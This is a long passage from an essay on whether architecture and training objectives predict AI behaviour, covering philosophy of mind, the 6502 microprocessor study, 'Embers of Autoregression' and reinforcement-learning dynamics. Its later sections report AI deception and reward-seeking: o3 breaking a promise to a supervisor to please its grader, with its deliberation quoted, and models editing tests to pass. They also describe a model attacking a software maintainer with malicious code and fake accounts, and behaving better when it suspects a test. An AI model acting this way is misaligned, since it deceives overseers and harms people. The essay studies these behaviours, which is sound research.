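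Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Economic laws about money apply to coins, cheques and strings of shell beads, which have almost nothing physical in common. Fodor concluded that sciences like economics and psychology have their own laws, which physics cannot replace, even though every payment is a physical event.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues point out in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) that neural networks trained on even simple arithmetic can learn different algorithms, and sometimes several at once, depending on their random starting weights and training settings. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37. It converted the numbers into angles and added them by rotation. A person would probably add normally and subtract 113, but nobody could distinguish the two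 methods from correct answers alone.

Jaegwon Kim replied to Fodor in 1992 with the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, finds that they all have some property, and then learns that every piece was jadeite, the tests give little reason to expect it in nephrite. Kim argued that if a psychological state has physically different forms, a law that holds for one form may fail for another. He thought psychology could still have laws, but that they would have to be explained separately for each kind of creature.

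One answer is that a shared pressure can make different mechanisms behave alike. Mechanical and electronic cash registers agree because the makers of both needed correct totals. But that need explains their agreement only on the kinds of sums that mattered to the makers. Similarly, two AI models that pass the same tests by different methods could behave differently on anything the tests left out.

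### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much scientists can learn from low-level data alone. They applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers already understand this processor at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check what the methods found.

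Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record the state of every transistor and interfere with any of them, a kind of access no neuroscientist has to a human brain. The recordings produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

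They chose three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's "behaviours". They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start, just as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is damaged. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only some of them.

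The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and have no special connection to any game. It would therefore be badly misleading, though natural, to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stops only *Donkey Kong*. An analysis of the wiring was similarly misleading because it sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

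Engineering students learn that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, stores the result if necessary, and repeats. The neuroscience methods revealed real structure in the data but didn't recover this account.

The study supports the objection only in the sense that the map of the transistors did not let the researchers work out how the processor computes. A computer could still use the map to reproduce the processor's behaviour exactly, so low-level facts can determine everything a system does even when people can't use them to understand it.

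The three games also illustrate the first half of the objection. The same processor runs all of them, and the program in memory determines which one appears, so knowing how the processor works is not enough to predict the game. In a language model, the transformer architecture is a bit like the processor, and the weights are a bit like the program. Knowing only that a system is a transformer is therefore not enough to predict most of its behaviour.

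Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. Researchers who study language models have had the most success with a similar approach, tracing one narrow skill at a time.

### "It only predicts the next token"

People often raise this objection to the claim that language models must be shallow because they only predict text. The best-known version of that claim comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

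Their argument depends more on the training data than on prediction itself. They hold that the meaning of an utterance involves something outside the words, such as what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that because a language model is trained only on the words, its output can't be based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or an idea of what the reader is thinking. The text seems meaningful because readers interpret it as they would a person's.

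Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. It taps into an undersea cable that carries messages between two people stranded on separate islands, and eventually learns to imitate one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

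On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that calling AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses different levels of optimisation. Unlike Marr's levels, these separate the processes that produce a mind from the thinking that results. Alexander compares people and language models as follows:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution selects for survival and reproduction | Companies design for profit |
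| Learning process | The brain predicts what it will sense next | The model predicts the next token |
| Result | A model of the world and ways of solving problems | A model of the world and ways of solving problems |
| Encoding | Strange geometric patterns in neurons | Strange geometric patterns in network activity |

Evolution shaped the brain by favouring people who had children, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about how to have more children, and a monk can choose celibacy.

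The learning process is closer to token prediction. Alexander relies on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. To simplify, a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Once the child can add, it follows the steps of addition rather than guessing the teacher's next word. Alexander argues that a model that learned by predicting tokens may likewise do something quite different when it solves a problem. For example, Claude uses an elaborate geometric calculation to predict where a line of text will end.

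This is a good answer to anyone who infers shallow thinking from the training objective alone. It shows that a predictor *could* think deeply, but not that any particular model does. The comparison with the brain is also inexact, since Byrnes argues that a language model, unlike the brain, turns its predictions directly into behaviour.

Alexander's argument doesn't rebut Bender and Gebru's main point, which is about learning from words without access to what they describe. He acknowledges that his critics have other arguments, some about how tokens differ from sensory data. But there is evidence against Bender and Gebru's conclusion in the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. It developed a representation of the board, so learning from symbols alone can produce a model of at least a very small world. Many recent models also learn from images and from the results of their own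 actions. It is still a philosophical question whether models can mean anything by what they write, but people could follow a model's reasoning without settling it.

Earlier attempts to infer the limits of neural networks from their mechanics are a reason for caution. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. In 2010 the philosopher Richard Samuels wrote that there were no remotely plausible accounts of human reasoning based on such networks. Both were discussing theories of the human mind, so the success of AI doesn't directly refute them. But it is harder to believe that neural networks are unsuited to reasoning in principle now that they help to prove famous theorems.

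### "It is built like a brain"

The objection also applies to a more reassuring argument. In 2023 Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, argued that deep learning systems and brains are similar in overall design. On his account, much of the cortex learns to predict sensory input and so builds a model of the world. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The prefrontal cortex learns to direct longer sequences of thought, which he compares to a controller learning to prompt a language model.

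He expected the first AGIs to be "human-like" in that they would use reinforcement learning built around a predictive model of the world. He also thought human values were mostly learned concepts, represented in ways such systems could share.

A reader replied that similar structures don't necessarily lead to similar large-scale behaviour, and gave several examples:

- Stockfish 1 and Stockfish 20, a weak and a strong version of the same chess program
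- the brains of a supervillain and an average person
- a transformer with random weights and one that has learned to predict text
- a transformer trained on the human internet and one trained on an alien internet

The last example is about training as well as structure, because the two models would share a learning rule and objective but learn from different data. The reader thought brains and AI systems resemble each other because certain structures are useful for almost any difficult task, whatever a system's values.

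These examples show that systems with a shared structure can still behave quite differently, but knowing that structure is still informative. Both versions of Stockfish follow the rules of chess and look ahead for strong moves, so someone who understands the weak version knows a good deal about the strong one. They can predict that it will usually win, even though they can't predict its moves. Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020, so early and recent versions differ in structure as well as strength.

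The supervillain example gives more reason to distrust an AI than to doubt that we could understand it. Villains have human brains, and other people can often follow their reasoning. An AI that resembled people as closely as a villain does could be legible and still very dangerous.

Millidge answered that he was describing near-term AGI, and that limited computing power would force such systems to take shortcuts, as people do. He agreed that this might not hold for superintelligence. The reader also pointed out that developers can do things with an AI that nobody can do with a person, such as running many copies with different instructions or connecting them directly to a search program. So even if the AI at the centre resembled a brain, the whole system might not behave like a person.

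### "Gradient descent made it"

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, accepts that gradient descent improves a network's score without favouring representations people can understand. The resulting network may still be understandable. Natural selection didn't favour understandable organs either, yet biologists have learned a great deal about how organs work.

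Researchers can also look for the patterns produced by constraints like a network's limited number of weights and fixed set of operations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* concludes that people could fully reverse-engineer neural networks, but that this would take about as much effort as reverse-engineering living things.

The comparison with biology shows that an indifferent process can produce something comprehensible, but not that the result will be easy to understand. People understand one another largely because they have similar brains and lives. Natural selection also produced octopuses, whose thinking is much harder for us to imagine.

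Kitouni and colleagues found that networks that had learned to reproduce data about atomic nuclei contained representations that closely matched concepts from nuclear physics. But the network that added by rotation used a method that would surprise most people. Gradient descent produced both, so knowing that it produced a network is little help in predicting which kind of method the network will use.

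### When does a low-level fact help?

The failure of these three arguments doesn't mean that low-level facts are useless. A simple test shows when one helps to predict behaviour. Let B be the behaviour in question, L the low-level fact, and K everything else we know. L is informative about B if

P(B | L, K) ≠ P(B | K)

A low-level fact L is informative about a behaviour B to the extent that learning L changes the probability we give to B. The same fact can therefore be very informative before a system has been tested and almost irrelevant after a thousand tests. It can also be informative about one behaviour but not another.

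Suppose that two people want to know whether a new model will solve a certain kind of mathematics problem. Anna ignores the training objective and gives it a 50% chance. Ben thinks a next-token predictor is unlikely to be good at mathematics and gives it 10%. Each is about as confident as someone who has already seen ten attempts, five of them successful in Anna's case and one in Ben's. The model then solves 180 out of 200 new problems, and they update their estimates for the next one:

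- Anna: (5 + 180) / (10 + 200) = 88%
- Ben: (1 + 180) / (10 + 200) = 86%

The training objective made a difference of 40 percentage points before the test but only 2 afterwards. Something similar has happened with advanced mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) still puts "reasoning" in quotation marks, but concedes that this may seem churlish after an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in May. In November, Claude helped to produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Knowing that these models began as text predictors now adds very little to our knowledge of whether they can do mathematics.

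Knowing the low-level mechanics of models may still help us predict what they will do outside the tests. Anna and Ben's estimates apply only to more problems of the same kind, and a model's method might not work on others. Kim raised this problem with jade, and high scores alone can't resolve it.

A low-level fact can also become more informative when combined with another. Rothschild compares predicting text with predicting video. Thirty seconds of low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Language leaves out most details and keeps the ones people care about. Rothschild argues that this is why next-token prediction led to general reasoning, while AI systems without extensive language training had not achieved it when he wrote in 2024. Knowing only that a system predicts what comes next would not help much in guessing whether it can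 reason, but also knowing what kind of data it predicts might.

### Predicting where errors will fall

The best evidence that the training objective can be informative comes from research on mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models learn mainly by predicting internet text (autoregression), they would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

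One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Each coded message has only one correct solution, but when a model is uncertain how to decode it, how natural a solution sounds can affect its answer.

Bayes' rule shows why. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

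P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a proposed solution fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that solution is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is 1 for the correct solution and 0 for every other, so the second has no effect on which solution is chosen, but a language model's estimates are less exact.

In one case, the correct solution was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the model estimated the first factor as 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 for "changed", but gave the sentence with "changed" 100 times the probability. The correct answer would score 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the wrong one 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the model would output the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that this calculation helps predict models' errors, not that models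 literally carry it out.

GPT-4 showed the expected pattern on several tasks:

| Task | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% for ordinary sentences | 13% for unlikely strings of words |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer was an ordinary sentence | 53% when it was an unlikely string of words |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% for the commonest version | 23% for a rare version |
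| Count letters | 97% when the answer was 30 | 17% when the answer was 29 |

The counting figures are from Ku and colleagues, who suggest that the model did better on 30 because that number appears more often in text.

The informativeness test can be applied to the cipher results. On an equal mix of ordinary and unlikely messages, GPT-4 would get about 32% right. Someone who knew only that figure would give every message a 32% chance of being right. Someone who also knew the training objective would expect the model to do better on ordinary messages than on unlikely ones, but couldn't tell from the objective how much better.

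The 2024 version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested five models and looked at all 25 possible shifts. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with these shifts but fewer than 3% with any other. On one message with a shift of 10, it answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

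A person who can undo a shift of 13 can almost certainly undo a shift of 12, because the rule is the same. An evaluator who tested GPT-4 on the popular ciphers and assumed it had learned the general rule would have been badly wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so the training objective did not give every model the same weakness, but it too did best on 13.

McCoy and colleagues had also predicted that the likelihood of the input would matter less than that of the output, because a model can often handle an unfamiliar input by generalising from similar ones. This was true of most tasks. The main exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, where a model can't work out an answer it hasn't seen before. The explanation is more convincing because it accounts for this exception as well as the main pattern.

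They stress that their results show some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that any are impossible. They also note that next-token prediction may not be the only possible cause. Any system that models the statistics of text would probably favour likely sentences, and any that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. Knowing that a model learned from the patterns in human text may therefore be more informative than knowing that it learned them one token at a time.

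### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a useful next test because its developers had also used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models but still decoded only 47% of the least likely messages, compared with 92% of the most likely. It also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the answer was unlikely.

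How common a task was mattered much less than before. o1 was right 100% of the time when it made acronyms from the first letters of words. When it used the second letters, a much rarer task, it was right 99.9% of the time but needed far more tokens. On some harder problems, o1 was still more accurate at the more common task. For example, when all the words began with *i*, it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

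Both stages of training could explain these results. Reinforcement learning rewarded o1 for solving reasoning problems, so o1 improved on tasks with definite rules. It had probably also learned from next-token prediction, so some of the old pattern remained. McCoy and colleagues suggest that ordinary computer code might avoid the problem on such tasks, since the likelihood of a sentence doesn't affect a program that shifts letters.

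Reinforcement learning may even strengthen some habits from earlier training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) examines models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, which could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems at first, and RLVR made the models use it increasingly often. On a separate test, code was more accurate at first, but the models gradually stopped using it there too. The study attributes this to a winner-take-all effect, in which training reinforces the solutions a model already finds most likely and suppresses other correct ones. Knowing how RLVR works could have helped someone predict this loss, which they would have missed if they had looked only at the rising scores on the training problems.

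Some models still have preferences of this kind. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them (*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, November 2026). The strings contained no evidence for any answer, but all three models favoured some shifts over others. One of Google's Gemma models strongly preferred a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think might reflect the popularity of Caesar's cipher. Meta's Llama model spread its guesses more widely and gave more weight to larger shifts.

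The training objective helps to explain why the models had preferences, but not why those preferences differed. Frequency alone would have suggested a preference for 13, the most common shift online, so the link to Caesar is only an after-the-fact explanation. None of these cipher studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may make too few mistakes on such simple tasks to show a pattern.

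Alexander's position is compatible with findings like these. On Astral Codex Ten, he accepts that people and AI systems will differ in some ways, perhaps important ones, because of "what specific prediction tasks each entity was trained on". He objects to using the training objective to dismiss AI thinking as unreal, but not to using it to predict an AI's strengths and weaknesses.

Similar errors can also arise in very different systems. Ku and colleagues describe research on whether people and GPT-4 give consistent probabilities. For any two events A and B, the following sum should equal zero:

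P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

If someone gives a 60% chance of rain, 50% of wind, 40% of both and 80% of at least one, the estimates contradict one another, because adding the first two and subtracting the last two gives −10 percentage points when it should give zero. GPT-4's estimates were inconsistent in much the same way as people's. Language models, like people, are also more likely to classify an argument as valid if its conclusion is believable.

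GPT-4 may have picked up these errors from human writing or developed them because it faced similar problems. Either way, someone familiar with human reasoning would have a good chance of anticipating them. That knowledge would be much less help in anticipating that a model can usually count 30 letters but not 29.

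## What training by reward does to a system's concepts and aims

Language models learn many of their concepts from human writing before they are trained by reward, so studying them can't isolate the effect of reward. A system that never learned from people is a better first example. A system's concepts, the categories it uses, are also distinct from its aims, the outcomes it uses them to bring about. Training by reward could change a system's aims while leaving its concepts human.

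### Chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Given a position, its network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, and a search program uses both to look ahead. All of its skill came from search, so if search alone leads away from human thinking, AlphaZero's concepts should be unfamiliar to people.

Many of the network's concepts turned out to be familiar. In a 2022 study in PNAS, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network at successive stages of training. They took many of these concepts from Stockfish, whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Simple probes could predict many of the concepts from the network's activity, and their predictions improved as training went on.

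The researchers also checked whether human concepts predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning, which would suggest that AlphaZero used those concepts. When they predicted the estimate from piece counts alone, the weight of each piece approached its conventional value, such as about nine pawns for a queen. Material predicted the estimate early in training, and subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility became important later. Many human beginners learn these concepts in much the same order.

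AlphaZero's choice of openings developed in a less human way. In the earliest recorded games, human players strongly preferred to start by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they took up the alternatives over centuries. AlphaZero tried everything at first, then narrowed its choices.

Lisa Schut and colleagues went looking for the concepts that people lack, in a study that appeared in PNAS in 2025. Their method had three main steps:

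1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line.
2. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it. After training on positions that illustrated the concept, the weaker version had to find the stronger one's moves more often in new positions.
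3. They discarded concepts that the patterns in human games could explain as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built around the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four improved. The study had few participants and no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the gain, and a player can learn to find AlphaZero's moves without forming exactly the concept behind them. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned from examples alone, without a verbal explanation.

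The two studies count against the simple claim that search produces alien concepts. People also learned chess partly by seeing which moves won, and they and AlphaZero seem to have reached many of the same ideas because they played by the same rules. But chess has one undisputed goal, and concepts like honesty don't apply to it. Finding human concepts in AlphaZero therefore does little to help predict what a reward-trained system would aim for in a world with more than one possible goal.

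### How reward makes a behaviour more common

A language model enters reinforcement learning (RL) with a huge stock of behaviours from its earlier training. Reward changes how often each one appears. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection AI, describes this change with an equation inspired by population genetics. In each batch of training, a behaviour's log-weight grows by

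c × π × A

Here c is a constant that depends on the training recipe, π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, and A is the average advantage of those attempts. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Increasing the log-weight by 0.1 multiplies the behaviour's weight relative to the alternatives by e^0.1, or about 1.11.

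Suppose again that a model succeeds in two attempts out of eight, this time at a programming task. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. In one successful and one failed attempt, the model opened the test file before writing any code. These two attempts have an average advantage of 0.58, so the log-weight of opening the test file grows by c × 0.25 × 0.58, or 0.14c. If c is 0.1 and nothing else changes, the weight of this behaviour increases about fourfold over 100 batches.

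Opening the test file spread because attempts that included it succeeded more often than average, although nobody had decided to reward it. If the model had also written long comments in four attempts, one of them successful, the average advantage of those attempts would be zero and the habit would not spread.

Since π appears in the equation, reward reinforces a behaviour that is already common faster than a rare one that works just as well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. It gives pretraining a lasting influence, because reward can act first on the habits a model picks up from human writing.

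That influence has limits. Beam's developers found that the model's behaviour just before RL helped predict its later behaviour, but some habits became much more or less common during RL. Their forecasts improved when they accounted for both how common a behaviour was and how much advantage it brought. They fitted the constant in their equation to a single training run, and also used the equation to forecast how often an automated grader would detect misbehaviour.

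In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research take up the same problem more generally, asking why some traits become more common during RL and which training pressures are responsible. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures so researchers can test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. If a model becomes more deceptive, for example, developers would want to know which pressure caused it before deciding what to change.

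The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. If each kind of task has its own special skill, spreading 10,000 practice attempts evenly over 1,000 kinds of task instead of ten cuts the practice each skill gets from 1,000 attempts to ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. In the toy model, even reward-seeking reasoning that was very rare at the start came to dominate if training was varied enough. The variety required followed a power law in how rare the reasoning was initially.

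In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour every general skill, including the ones developers want. How much it favours pleasing the grader depends on how much that strategy adds once a model is already good at the tasks.

### Does the model serve its grader or its users?

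A model whose aim is to help its users will behave the same as one whose aim is a high score, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

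They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, and trained models to predict them. The documents might imply, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model read documents implying the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is how far behaviour shifts towards the grader:

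(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

For most of their results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that they could compare habits that were already very common or very rare with the rest. They chose trivial matters of style because neither option is better, so a model has little reason to pick one except somebody's preference.

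The method requires the two parties to conflict. It failed in early experiments, where the researchers changed beliefs about one party at a time. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Its behaviour therefore didn't show which party it was trained to please. Setting two parties against each other removes that ambiguity. On versions of an open model trained to please a known party, the revised method mostly identified the right one, although a version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

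Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law (the control). Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected every pairing. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

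They also tested a more important choice, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

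In each case, the model had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Swapping the beliefs changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The 87% was also close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if finishing the task was what mattered.

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that RL had improved its character.

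A further check used two open models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing programming tests and that had learned to edit the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5 the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

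All of this evidence about the course of RL comes from one training run, and mostly from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a result is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their own procedure many times before it worked reliably. Still, the failure makes it unsafe to assume that every RLVR run does what o3's did.

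It is also unclear exactly what aim a grader-pleasing model has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers a wider family of motives that training could favour because each leads a system to act in ways that training reinforces. For example, a system might care about its reward over a whole episode, or about the credit its individual actions receive. These motives can produce the same conduct during training and different conduct afterwards, so people could predict a model's behaviour well for months and still be slightly wrong about its aim.

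### What happens to the concepts?

The test only works if o3 has concepts of graders, users and developers that roughly match the ones in the documents. Højmark and colleagues expected that it would, because keeping track of who talks to it, who scores it and who trains it is useful to any capable model. Their results suggest that RL left these concepts recognisable but changed which of them guided the model's choices.

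Reward can also sharpen a concept that people rarely use in writing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's examination of Claude Fable 5, in which probes showed that the model internally distinguished tasks whose grading was easy to cheat from tasks where cheating was hard. The distinction grew stronger over training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the model was using the representation. People don't usually sort tasks this way, but they can understand the category, since some students also notice which exams are marked carelessly.

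In an even clearer example, the late version of o3 recalled in a written deliberation that the leadership treated lying as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail an honest refusal, and decided to make the promise and break it. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The example shows that a model can apply the human concept of deception correctly and deceive anyway. The researchers picked it for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often models reason like this.

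A more serious case occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and a live internet connection. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that nobody was harmed.

The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why. The model attacked just as often when the researchers told it that its target was a real person with no part in the test, which suggests that the attacks weren't due to a misunderstanding about the target. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. The model had a concept of harm that agreed with ours, but that concept didn't govern what it did in the middle of a task.

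The incident doesn't show that training by reward caused the gap. People also do things they would condemn if asked, and a model could have learned that from them. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have held back because their aims were better or because they were better at guessing when they were being watched.

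This is a mixed result for anyone hoping to follow an AGI's thinking. Asking a system about right and wrong can reveal whether it has the relevant concept, and its answers may be sincere in the sense that nothing in them is false. But those answers are poor evidence of what it will do when a task gives it a reason to act otherwise.

### Byrnes's forecast of ruthless AGI

Steven Byrnes expects this gap to become much wider. He predicts that superintelligence, a higher threshold than AGI, will be a "ruthless sociopath" unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He means that it will be indifferent to people's welfare, and to norms such as honesty, except where they affect its own goals. It might be polite for years if that served those goals. He argues that imitation can take a system only so far, and that to go further it must search for actions by their consequences. Such a search looks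 for whatever means best achieve its objective, and nobody yet knows how to write an objective that would make the system care about people for their own sake.

Such a search can turn a harmless goal into a dangerous one. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging the human. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". As evidence, Byrnes points to reinforcement learning before language models, when researchers regularly found that their programs had exploited a badly chosen reward. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It crashed and caught fire, but scored higher than human players usually did.

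The boat example shows that search can find loopholes, but the boat had no concept of a race to disregard. The late version of o3 is closer to what Byrnes describes, since it had a concept of the rule it was breaking. But it supports his forecast less than it seems to, because he thinks the danger lies mainly in a future brain-like system and regards today's language models as mostly products of imitation.

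In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes reluctantly put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 90%. He conceded that language models could already do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess. He had also stopped saying that they would "plateau", because they might keep improving indefinitely in some respects, as chess programs do, while remaining weak in others. He still expected them to struggle more the further a task was from their training data, and thought they could not wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves.

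Shapira, who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, said that using Claude Code had changed his mind on one point. He had expected that any system able to carry out long tasks would try to pursue its goal without limit, but Claude Code does its work, stops and waits for the next command. Byrnes answers that a system built on different principles need not have the same disposition. This is consistent with his argument, but it means that the good behaviour of present systems can hardly count as evidence against it.

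Another reader of Byrnes's argument brought up Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It played ruthlessly but never tried to bribe a judge, because it had no model of anything beyond the board. A stock-trading system might be equally single-minded and harmless. Byrnes agreed that narrow systems can be safe for this reason. He doubts that this helps, because people will also want systems that run whole companies, and those systems have to reason about the wider world, including judges.

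### How much of a model does RL change?

If language models lead to AGI, Byrnes's forecast depends on whether reward eventually overwhelms what they learned from people. Some measurements suggest that RL changes surprisingly little. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports an experiment on 250 hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. RL made the model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts by only 0.4 percentage points. RL made successful solutions more frequent without adding many new ones.

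The changes RL makes to a model's weights can also be simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven RL methods. The change to each layer is a large table of numbers, which can be split into a sum of simpler patterns. Keeping only the strongest pattern preserved over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. That pattern also developed so steadily that researchers could predict its later form from early in training.

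These results support Byrnes's view that RL mostly selects among abilities a model already has. They are less reassuring about how a model will behave. A model that cheats in one attempt out of 100 has the same abilities as one that cheats in 90, and checking whether cheating ever appears in 256 attempts would probably not distinguish them, though users would notice the difference immediately. The experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that a simple change inside a model can have broad effects.

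The amount of RL has grown a great deal. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that RL now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance, though much of that power goes into generating attempts. Beam's developers pretrained their model on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, so RL used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. The model made more than 100 million attempts during RL.

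Byrnes distinguishes how much computing power RL uses from how much it influences a model. RL could use most of the computing power and still leave the model's character largely as pretraining made it. He would expect ruthlessness only once reward had diluted the effects of pretraining to almost nothing, as in his thought experiment about models sealed in a box for thousands of years. On his account, the difference between o3's early and late versions is a small, early change in the direction he predicts, and nobody knows how far a practical AGI would have to go in that direction.

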